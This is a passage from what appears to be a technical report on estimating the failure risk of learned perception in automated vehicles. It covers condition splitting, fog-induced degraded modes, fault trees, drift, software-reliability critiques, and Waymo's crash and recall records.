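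The worst case puts the "good" components at a failure probability of exactly ε and the "bad" ones just above L, where testing is least likely to expose them. If the analyst starts out 90% confident that the failure probability is at most ε = 0.0001, about 830 failure-free demands give 95% confidence that it is at most L = 0.001. Starting from 50% confidence takes about 3,270 demands, more than the 2,995 required without any prior knowledge.

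The savings therefore depend on strong earlier evidence, which Zhao and colleagues note is hard to obtain for deep learning. Justifying 90% confidence would be especially hard for a condition that barely appears in the training data.

### Letting data choose the conditions

Analysts can also use a decision tree to find the conditions, as uncertainty wrappers do. If the tree chooses its splits by the reduction in variance, each split reduces it by w × a(1 − a) × d². The split adds exactly the same amount to the joint failure estimate for two similar channels, so this criterion favors the divisions that matter most to a redundant system.

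The tree should not use the same data to choose conditions and to estimate their failure probabilities. If every demand has a true failure probability of 5%, there is a 91% chance that at least one of ten groups of 30 demands contains no failures. Because the tree splits the data where failure rates differ, it may separate that group and label it safe. Fresh data would correct the estimate, and requiring a minimum number of demands per group makes the problem less likely.

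A second weakness, familiar from uncertainty wrappers, is that the estimate changes abruptly at the boundary between two groups. One remedy is to average the groups' estimates, weighting each by the probability that the true value belongs to that group. Suppose the failure probability is 2% below 3 millimetres of rain an hour and 8% above it. If the sensor has a standard error of 0.5 millimetres and reads 3.1, there is a 42% chance that the true value is below 3, and the weighted estimate is 5.5%. The jump makes little difference to a total over all demands, but it matters if the vehicle slows down or hands over control at the boundary.

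### Conditions without failures

The methods differ most when a condition has produced no failures. The table shows their results after 0, 30 and 3,000 failure-free demands, using the values of m, k, c and ε from the examples.

| Method | What it assumes | 0 demands | 30 demands | 3,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salay and colleagues' margin | The observed rate is exact when it is zero | No result | 0 | 0 |
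| Zero-failure bound, 95% | Nothing beyond independent demands | 1 | 0.095 | 0.0010 |
| CUBICS | One earlier success and one earlier failure | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.0003 |
| Partial pooling | The condition resembles the others | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.0007 |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 90% prior confidence in 0.0001 | 90% confidence in 0.001 | 90% confidence in 0.001 | 99% confidence in 0.001 |

The small-cell method has no row because its result depends on where the correct label comes from. If a cell contains labelled points, the estimate comes from the model's answers at random points nearby. If the cell contains none, the method relies on the model being mostly right there.

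All the methods except the first give usable and fairly similar results with 3,000 demands, but with 30 the results depend more on the choice of method than on the data. The zero-failure bound is the easiest to defend in a safety argument because it needs no prior beliefs. Partial pooling is better for estimating the most likely risk, provided the analyst has checked that the conditions with little data resemble the others.

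### When to stop splitting

A further split is worthwhile only if it could noticeably change the risk estimate. For two similar channels, the analyst can calculate w × a(1 − a) × d² at both ends of the confidence interval for d and compare the results with a tolerance chosen in advance, such as 10% of the current estimate. If the smallest plausible change exceeds the tolerance, the analyst should split the condition. If the largest is below it, the analyst can stop splitting. Otherwise, testers need to collect more data.

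Suppose testers recorded 1,000 independent encounters, with each weather condition as common as it is in use, and found 9 failures in 900 encounters in clear weather, 16 in 80 in thin fog and 14 in 20 in thick fog.

| Proposed split | Failures in each part | Possible increase | Tolerance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog into thin and thick | 16 of 80; 14 of 20 | 0.0013 to 0.0083 | 0.0009 | Split |
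| Clear weather into day and night | 4 of 600; 5 of 300 | 0 to 0.0001 | 0.0013 | Stop |
| Thick fog into day and night | 8 of 10; 6 of 10 | 0 to 0.0018 | 0.0013 | Collect more data |

The intervals are rough for groups as small as ten, but the comparison shows why the number of encounters alone is a poor guide to whether a condition should be split further. Clear weather has plenty of data for another split, but the result would hardly change, while a difference between day and night could matter in thick fog even though there is little data for it.

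For a single channel, whether to split a condition depends on how much the total would change if the mix within that condition shifted. This change is w × d × the change in proportion. If thick fog increases from a fifth to half of all fog, the total changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015, which is enough to justify the split on any route where such a shift is plausible.

Some divisions are useful only for analysis. Dividing conditions by pedestrians' clothing may help an analyst estimate joint failures from labelled recordings, but a car cannot slow down in response to the pale clothing of a person it has not detected.

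While the data are inconclusive, the cautious choice is to keep the doubtful part separate and use its upper bound. This applies to the crowded scenes in the stopped-car study, although a few hundred more frames might allow the analyst to merge them with the ordinary scenes.

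## How a system responds to a degraded component

Labelling fog as a degraded state in a risk model reduces a car's risk only if the system detects that state in time and drives differently because of it. The model therefore also needs to show how quickly the system responds, how often it fails to respond, and what drawbacks the response has.

### Fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) finds that automotive researchers often use these terms without defining them, and sometimes with conflicting meanings. It proposes a scheme based on four questions. A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Nominal performance is what engineers expect from the system when it has no fault.

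| Class | Fault present? | Safe state? | Function available? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | Yes | Yes | At least nominal |
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | No | Either | Any |

Whether something counts as fail-safe, fail-operational or fail-degraded depends on which faults are present and which part of the system the analyst is looking at. In one example, two motors steer a car, and one switches itself off after a fault. That motor is fail-safe. The steering system is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque that normal steering needs. If the other motor supplies less torque but still enough to drive safely, the steering system is fail-degraded.

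The scheme is hard to apply to a learned detector that finds 99% of pedestrians in clear weather and 80% in fog. If its nominal performance is 99% everywhere, the detector performs below nominal in fog without having a fault, so it fits none of the five classes. If engineers set a separate nominal value of 80% for fog, the detector counts as operational there. That label would be misleading, because the scheme assumes that a system without faults can always maintain a safe state. Stolte and colleagues state that their definitions assume engineers have fully accounted for technological limitations, and they leave the extension to ISO 21448 for later work.

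A separate nominal value for each condition is still useful for finding faults. If the detector finds only 60% of pedestrians in the same fog, the lens may be dirty. But to decide how to drive, the system has to compare the detector's current performance with what the vehicle's speed requires. The 60-metre detection range from the earlier braking example is too short at 100 km/h but sufficient up to about 77 km/h. A range of 30 metres is sufficient up to about 50 km/h. The detector then counts as degraded as long as some restricted way of driving is safe, and as failed when none is.

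### Restricting the operating domain during a drive

Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposes adjusting the operational design domain (ODD) during a drive to match what the system can currently do. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) outlines the resulting design, in which health monitors report the condition of the subsystems and a manager determines which restrictions apply. Another monitor checks whether the system is operating within those restrictions, and a supervisor selects the driving mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

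Colwell starts from a system failure. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) compares this case with "micro-ODDs", small parts of the domain with their own driving style, such as driving more slowly on ice. A detector in fog is closer to the micro-ODD case, because only the weather has changed, and a health monitor that looks for broken parts would find nothing wrong. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a monitor meant to cover both cases. It passes information about performance insufficiencies as well as hardware problems to the software that plans the vehicle's behaviour, so that the vehicle attempts only manoeuvres it can perform.

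A system can enforce only restrictions it can check. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) writes the operational design domain as a set of statements that are true or false at a given time and place, but a vehicle may have no sensor for some of them, such as smoke in the air. Dario and colleagues point out that domain boundaries set for the whole system do not always match those that matter for the learned component. For example, a visibility limit of 150 metres would be too low for a detector whose miss rate starts to climb when visibility falls below 200 metres.

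*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) distinguishes three policies for a vehicle after a fault: continue driving normally, continue in a degraded mode, or only perform a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Each policy needs different capabilities, so engineers cannot decide which hardware is redundant until they have chosen a policy. The paper also checks sensing in each direction separately. A car that has lost a side sensor may still sense enough to continue in its lane, but not enough to cross another lane and pull over. The vehicle and its parameters are invented, so the study demonstrates a method but does not validate a design.

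Choosing a new way of driving can take seconds, which is too slow for critical errors, so *Supporting Safe Decision Making* suggests that a separate, faster fallback layer may be necessary. Stolte and colleagues describe one called Safe Halt. The normal driving software keeps an emergency path ready, and Safe Halt can follow it to a stop using its own obstacle detection. This protects against a computer failure, but thick fog could impair both Safe Halt's sensors and those used for normal driving.

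### What late and missed detections cost

A car that drives into fog at 100 km/h may take five seconds to detect the change if its filter counts withheld outputs over a window of 50, at ten outputs a second. Slowing to 50 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes another seven seconds, by which time the car has driven about 280 metres into the fog.

An example with invented numbers shows how this delay affects the risk. Over 1,000 hours of driving, the car passes through 100 fog banks, spending six minutes in each. Hazardous events occur at a rate of 0.0001 per hour in clear weather, 0.05 in fog at full speed and 0.001 in fog at reduced speed. As a cautious simplification, the full-speed rate applies until the car has finished slowing down.

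| Response to fog | Expected events in fog | Expected events in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.599 |
| Immediate | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| After 12 seconds | 0.026 | 0.125 |
| After 60 seconds | 0.092 | 0.191 |
| After 12 seconds, but one fog bank in ten goes undetected | 0.074 | 0.173 |

For a fog bank of length T, the expected number of events is

q × h × T + (1 − q) × [h × d + r × (T − d)]

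where q is the probability that the system never detects the fog, d is the delay, and h and r are the event rates at full and reduced speed. In the last row of the table, the ten undetected fog banks cause about two thirds of all events in fog. Halving the delay would prevent 0.007 events, while halving the share of undetected fog banks would prevent 0.024.

Undetected states can also distort the risk model. The car would log 8.7 hours in the degraded state and 991.3 hours in the nominal one, because it would record undetected fog as normal driving. An analyst who applied the clear-weather rate to all the nominal hours would expect 0.108 events in total, but the true figure is 60% higher. The failure rate for the nominal state needs to account for undetected fog.

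*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes what may be a real case. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras, and separate software is supposed to detect when glare or something in the air, for instance, impairs them. NHTSA identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

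In March 2026, NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation, which covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. The investigation was still open in August, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer some questions. The incidents do not provide a value for q, because the document does not show how often the software correctly detected poor visibility, and NHTSA suspects that some crashes are missing from the data.

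In the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A detector and its monitor can easily fail together if they use the same cameras. Orf and colleagues warn more generally that a component's self-diagnosis may be overconfident and have the same faults as the component.

### Entering and leaving the state

Each change of mode carries its own risk. For example, a driver behind may react too late when the car slows down. If each slowdown causes 0.0001 hazardous events on average, slowing down reduces the total risk only if the fog lasts at least seven more seconds.

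More drastic responses need a stronger justification. If pulling over and stopping causes 0.002 events, it is safer than continuing at full speed when the fog lasts more than about two and a half minutes. It is safer than driving slowly only if the fog lasts more than two hours, even assuming the parked car is in no further danger. Stolte and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state, since the remaining risk may still be unacceptable. A car standing in a motorway lane in fog is an example.

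Switching becomes a serious problem when conditions stay close to a limit. Suppose visibility stays at exactly 150 metres for six minutes, and the car slows down whenever its sensor reads below 150. The sensor takes a reading every ten seconds, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 metres. Half the readings then fall below the limit, and the car enters the restricted mode about nine times. Across the 90 detected fog banks, this switching would add 0.081 events, more than the 0.074 from the fog itself. That figure doesn't count the time the car spends back at full speed.

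Separate thresholds for entry and exit largely solve this. If the car slows down below 150 metres but speeds up again only above 170, it will return to full speed less than once on average during those six minutes. An exit threshold of 200 metres would practically rule out an early return. However, a wider gap between the thresholds also keeps the car driving slowly for longer as the fog lifts. The size of the gap should therefore depend on the sensor's errors and on how disruptive each switch is.

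Some textbooks reviewed by Stolte and colleagues require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until someone takes an additional measure, such as an external reset. This suits a broken part, but a car that stopped for fog would have to wait for a reset even after the fog cleared. *Automated vehicles* (2026), which deals with leaving a minimal risk condition, lists local fog banks and flash ice alongside hardware faults and software errors as driving failures within the ODD. The rule for leaving that condition has to distinguish between these causes, because fog clears without a repair.

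### Degraded operation in dynamic fault trees

An ordinary fault tree shows which combinations of events cause a failure, but not the order of those events. Dynamic fault trees add gates that represent order, such as one for a backup that starts only when the main unit fails. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019) used these trees to compare designs for automated driving. Their software converts each tree into a Markov chain, a set of states with rates for moving between them, and labels the degraded and failed states.

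The table compares three of their designs. In the first two, a simpler safety path takes over if the nominal path fails. The first design runs the safety path on two processors, and the second runs it on one processor with extra error checking. In the third, a fallback path stays off until the system needs it. A system counts as degraded once the backup is in control. The lifetime is 10,000 hours.

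| Measure | Two safety processors | One safety processor | Fallback path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Probability of becoming degraded or failing | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| Probability of failing without being degraded first | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Mean time from degradation to failure | 230,000 hours | 21,000 hours | 160,000 hours |
| Worst-case figure once degraded | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
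| Probability of becoming degraded and then failing within one hour | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Ghadhab and colleagues' formula defines the worst-case figure as the probability of surviving from the worst degraded state, but the values make more sense as failure probabilities. If they were survival probabilities, the design with one safety processor would look the most reliable once degraded, even though it fails soonest on average.

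Almost all failures occur without a degraded stage, so limiting degraded driving to one hour hardly affects the total. This is partly because the system needs all four of its actuators, the devices that control the brakes, engine and steering. At the assumed rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour each, the actuators contribute about 0.004 to the total, which a second computing path cannot reduce.

The fog example shows the same pattern for a different reason, since 88% of the events in fog occur before the car has slowed down or when it never does. Ghadhab and colleagues' figures do not cover this kind of failure. The researchers use illustrative failure rates and assume the perception software has no faults of its own. In their model, a transient fault either makes the system fail at once or disappears, so it cannot produce a degraded state that the vehicle enters and leaves many times. They leave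 combining transient faults with degraded states to future work.

### When the driving policy receives a late detection

After a late detection, the driving policy (the software that decides how to respond) may still avoid an accident. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* examines how much this matters. It models a car moving between eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. Each time a hazard appears, perception may detect it late.

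In one set of experiments, perception initially missed one hazard in 10,000. The policy never failed after a timely detection, but failed at a rate of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³ after a late one. The probability of an accident over 9,100 hours was only around 0.01%. Another set also let the policy fail after timely detections. It produced the earlier finding that failures after timely detections dominate when perception is reliable. Varying the failure rate after late detections from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ made hardly any difference.

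A rough calculation shows that this finding holds only when perception is very reliable. If perception overlooks a share p of hazards, late detections contribute p times the policy's failure rate after a late detection, and timely ones contribute 1 − p times the rate after a timely detection. With rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, late detections account for about 1% of policy failures when p = 0.0001, half when p = 0.01, and more than 90% when p = 0.1, which is plausible for a detector in fog. The paper describes even a value of 0.001 as very optimistic. In a degraded state, the policy's ability to recover from late detections could matter more than anything else it does.

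Both sets of experiments also assume that no accident happens before the hazard is detected. The average delays in the model are only about one to three seconds, but this assumption still leaves out the danger of detecting a hazard too late to respond. The model also has no lasting degraded state, because perception has the same chance of failure at every new hazard of a given type. According to the paper, the approach should scale to many more operating conditions. An analyst could add fog at full speed and fog at speeds below 15 m/s, where the model treats every accident as minor, and calculate how much slowing down reduces the risk of a serious accident.

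## Whether failure rates stay constant

A failure rate measured last year is useful in this year's risk model only if it still holds. Engineers who disagree about whether failure rates are constant often have different claims in mind:

- The model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
- The error rate within each operating condition stays the same, so a detector that missed 30% of pedestrians in fog last year will miss 30% this year.
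- The mix of conditions stays the same, so fog makes up the same share of demands.

A frozen detector always gives the same output for the same image, but its error rates can still change if the mix of images changes. In the earlier example with thin and thick fog, the miss rate in fog would rise from 30% to 45% if thick fog increased from a fifth to half of all fog.

An analyst who recorded thin and thick fog separately would see this as a change in how often each occurs. But narrower conditions cannot account for concept drift, in which the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, if a country changes the meaning of a road marking, images that the model used to interpret correctly now have a different correct answer.

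### Splitting a change into its parts

If each condition has a share w of demands and an error rate e, the total error rate is the sum of w × e over all conditions. When the shares change by Δw and the error rates by Δe, the total changes by

Σ e × Δw + Σ w × Δe + Σ Δw × Δe

The first sum is the part due to the mix, the second is the part due to errors within conditions, and the third is their interaction. In the earlier two-condition example, the detector missed 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 30% in fog. Doubling the share of fog from 10% to 20% raises the total error rate from 0.039 to 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.068. The model and its error rates in clear weather and fog are unchanged, so the whole increase comes from the mix.

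Suppose engineers update the detector during the same period. The new version misses fewer pedestrians in fog (20%) but more in clear weather (1.5%).

| Part | Calculation | Change in total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0.01 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.1 | +0.0290 |
| Errors within conditions | 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × (−0.1) | −0.0055 |
| Interaction | (−0.1) × 0.005 + 0.1 × (−0.1) | −0.0105 |
| All | | +0.0130 |

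In the same weather, the old version would have had an error rate of 0.068, compared with 0.052 for the updated version. Someone who compared only the overall error rates before and after the update would see a rise from 0.039 to 0.052 and might withdraw the update.

A steady total miss rate can be misleading too. If the share of demands in fog halves to 5% while the miss rate in fog rises from 30% to 59%, the total stays at 0.039.

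A change in the mix of cases can also make a model less useful even as its total error rate falls. Suppose a hospital model detects 90% of patients with an infection and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the hospital moves it from wards where 10% of patients are infected to wards where 2% are, its total error rate falls from 5.5% to 5.1%. But the share of its alerts that are false rises from 33% to 73%, and staff may begin to ignore the alerts.

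### The case against failure rates for software

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that statistical methods borrowed from hardware produce overly optimistic failure rates for software. They are writing about conventional programs, but similar objections apply to learned components. Together they form an argument with four premises:

1. The model is deterministic, so it does not fail at random.
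2. The world changes, so past inputs do not represent future ones.
3. Each update replaces the component, so evidence about the old version no longer applies.
4. Rare conditions cause much of the harm, and testers see too few of them to measure a rate.

The conclusion is that a risk model cannot use a failure rate for such a component.

A deterministic program can still fail at unpredictable times. In a 2016 reply quoted by Daniels and Tudor, Ladkin and Littlewood say that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail in them, but that nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise. The randomness is in the demands, as in Pai's formula. Pai also proves that the failure probability of a yes-or-no classifier equals its generalisation error, the expected error on inputs from a given distribution. Testers can estimate this probability only if their test data come from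 the same distribution as the inputs in use.

Daniels and Tudor make a better objection, that a program's probability of success may change from one run to the next because most programs store information between runs. In their example, a program counts its runs, and the counter returns to zero after 65,535, which causes an error. Someone who watched 65,535 correct runs would be very confident in the program just before it failed. The tracker in the component also stores information between images, although a detector that treats each image separately does not.

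Their example of a changing environment is a program that cannot handle leap days. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A detector tested only from April to October has the same problem with snow, and neither more testing in those months nor more cars would help. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour is not the same as running one copy for a million hours. For example, a thousand cars in one city on one day all drive in the same weather.

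A failure rate that varies regularly is still usable. Betschinske and colleagues note that the Poisson model behind the road-test targets in ISO 21448 assumes the expected number of events is proportional to the distance driven. If events are more common in winter, a test that covers a typical year can still give the correct annual average, but a summer test will give too low a figure.

Daniels and Tudor are largely right that a reliability claim does not carry over to an updated component, because it applies only to the version that engineers tested, on the same hardware and with an identical operational profile. Their rule that a test must start again after any failure is too strict. A failure raises the number of demands needed, but those already completed still count as long as nobody changes the component. This matters for perception models, which fail often enough that a failure-free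 test may be impossible.

The most frequent faults in a program tend to appear first in testing, so each later fix removes less risk. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of execution.

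The premises therefore support using a failure rate only for a stated version, profile and period, and even then there may be no usable rate for the rarest conditions.

### Carrying evidence over to a new environment or version

Littlewood and Strigini think software should be subject to numerical requirements when the rest of a risk analysis uses them. But they explain that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. In 1993, engineers could not use measurements from one environment to predict reliability in another because they had no way to describe how demanding each environment was.

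Perception models are easier in this respect. Littlewood and Strigini observe that conventional programs fail because of unexpected combinations of events, not because an identifiable stress becomes too great. Fog and distance are identifiable stresses, and a detector's error rate usually rises with them. An analyst can therefore measure the error rate in each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs on a new route. The method still depends on choosing conditions that capture the important differences, and it is easy to miss some, as the thresholds that Patel and Jung moved between datasets show.

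Updates are harder because, as Littlewood and Strigini put it, the potential increase in unreliability from a bad fix "is unbounded". Evidence about the old version supports the new one only to the extent that engineers can show the change did not reduce reliability. Suppose they are 99% confident that the old version met its limit and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. They can then be at least 0.99 + 0.90 − 1 = 89% confident that the new version meets the limit. Further evidence about the old version could raise this minimum to at most 90%.

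*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes more elaborate methods of this kind. For example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to combine evidence of safe operation before a change with assumptions that the change was an improvement. Those assumptions are easier to defend for a corrected line of code than for a retrained network, in which every weight may have changed.

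Another option is to release the new version gradually. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose this for new types of system. The operator limits exposure at first and expands as safe operation accumulates. A simple calculation shows why the steps need to be small. With the same starting assumption as in CUBICS, the probability of m more demands without a failure after n failure-free demands is

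(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 3,000 failure-free demands, the probability of completing the next 333 without failure is 90%, but for the next 3,000 it is 50%. Operators need other evidence, such as component tests, to justify larger batches of demands.

Even a long period without failures can be weak evidence if the demands are too similar. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that test results are independent. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because an extremely long run of successes may suggest that the tests keep repeating the same easy case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this fall does not happen if the software might be completely free of faults,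 as a simple nuclear protection system might be. This exception does not plausibly apply to a pedestrian detector in city traffic.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis provide a large set of field data. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's figure that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026. Waymo also publishes results by city, here for the period up to March 2026:

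| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% |
| All | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |

The human crash rate varies much more between the cities than Waymo's does, so the 82% reduction depends heavily on where the cars drive. If Waymo had divided its miles equally between Phoenix and Los Angeles, and each city's crash rates had stayed the same, the reduction would have been 67%.

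The time of day also matters. In an earlier study by Waymo (2026), 53% of the crashes its cars avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The company acknowledges that the benchmark in its city data does not adjust for time of day. If more customers traveled in the daytime, the reduction in crashes could change even if the software and the cities stayed the same.

The definition of a crash can reverse the ranking of cities. *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that covers 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and includes crashes without injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's injury figures, by contrast, show the largest reduction in San Francisco.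 The two sets of results also use different periods and benchmarks, so they do not show that Waymo's cars became safer in San Francisco.

The cumulative figure also moves slowly when the crash rate changes. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at about 170 million miles. If its injury crash rate had doubled during the 50 million miles after March 2026, and the benchmark had stayed the same, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from Waymo's record because its software constantly changes. Reporting a rate for each software version would address this problem better than reporting a larger total.

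### Construction zones before and after an update

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

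The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because an incident without an injury is not counted in an injury crash rate, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Even if driving into construction zones caused one injury crash every 50 million miles, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.71 to 0.73 per million miles. That rate can support the claim that Waymo's cars have caused fewer injuries on city streets than human drivers would have, but it does not give the probability that the current software will recognise the next freeway closure.

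NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes similar incidents earlier in the year. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software on all of them between 16 and 29 June. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and passenger rides returned gradually from late July.

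These reports list 13 entries before the recall and three after it. Cars with the same software that reach the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so it is safer to count days with entries. The reports list three such days before the recall and one after it. If the cars had met equally many closures in both periods, these counts would be compatible with anything from a 99% reduction to a fourfold increase. The actual number of closures is not public, and there may have been other incidents. California's regulator cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

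The recall would also make it hard to attribute any improvement to perception. Waymo made its software better at recognising construction zones, changed how it weighs them against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed how it handles planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. The number of entries does not show whether a car failed to recognise a closure or recognised it and drove in anyway.

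To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 varied closures without entering any. Simulations and test tracks could provide many of these closures, if the cars behave there as they do on real freeways.

Flooded roads caused a similar problem. *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* (Fox Business) reports that on 20 April an empty car detected a flooded section of road, slowed down and drove on. A recall followed. Two weeks later, Waymo suspended service in four cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). As with construction zones, one can learn very little about such a rare condition from a total crash rate.

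### When a rate should expire

An analyst can set a rule for when each failure rate expires, starting by recording the software version and conditions it covers. Salako and Muhammad give the example of version 5.2 driving in a dry urban area by day, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 m/s. They recommend logging the version, the conditions and the type of any failure with every decision. They show that when the data omit failure types, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

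The next step is to set limits on the profile. Suppose the risk model allows a total error rate of 0.05, and the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 30% in fog. The share of fog can then rise to

(0.05 − 0.01)/(0.30 − 0.01) = 13.8%

before the total exceeds the limit. Engineers can monitor this share with weather data and do not need to know which outputs were wrong. But they will not notice if the detector gets worse within fog.

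Detecting a change in the failure rate requires labelled demands, for which someone has established the correct answer. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, testers need about 1,200 independent labelled demands. For a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02%, they need about 120,000. At 200 labels a day, the first test takes six days and the second takes 600. In both cases, the test needs a sample with about 25 failures to detect the change reliably. Testers also have to allow for repeated testing, because a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise two or three false alarms a year.

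Some labels are hard to obtain because the system's response changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, which adds another source of error. Hospitals face the same difficulty when an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the predicted illness never develops.

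Broad risk categories can also hide drift. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an example in which an aircraft's learned perception may stray further from the correct position before the system disengages it. The calculated risk of one consequence rises by a factor of 1.49 but stays in the same risk category. A monitor should therefore track the calculated risk as well as its category.

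After an update, engineers can first run the old and new versions on the same recordings. Suppose the old version fails in 40 of 10,000 encounters. The new one corrects 30 of those failures but introduces 20 others, so it fails in 30. The failure rate has fallen by a quarter, but two thirds of the remaining failures are new, and they may occur in a condition where errors do more harm. Engineers therefore need a new estimate of the failure rate for each condition. This also applies when the supplier changes the model, as providers of hosted language models sometimes do.

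| Reason for expiry | Are labels needed? | What this rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New version of any part of the component | No | Changes that the supplier does not announce |
| Share of a condition outside its limits | No | Worse performance within a condition |
| Alarm from a drift test | Yes | Small changes, and changes in rare conditions |
| Serious failure in one condition | For that event | Failures that nobody notices |
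| Fixed date | No | Changes before that date |

The fixed date is a fallback for changes the other rules miss. It should come before the start of any season the data do not cover.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field, which includes checking whether their risk estimate at release was accurate. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a rule for safety performance indicators, the measured limits that UL 4600 attaches to safety claims. Confidence in a claim rises slowly while the indicator stays within its limit and falls immediately when it does not. This asymmetry suits rare and dangerous conditions, because an operator cannot wait for 25 cars to drive into construction zones before concluding that the failure rate has doubled. A single entry should be enough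 for the operator to stop using the estimated rate for that condition until engineers have investigated the cause.

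## Failure states of a language model's answer

The developers of a stop-sign detector specify what it must find and how accurately, so the same test applies to every image. A general-purpose language model has no such specification, and what its answer must do depends mostly on the request. For example, an answer that leaves out an old prescription may be adequate when a user asks for a three-line summary of a patient's record, but fail when a user asks for every drug the patient has taken.

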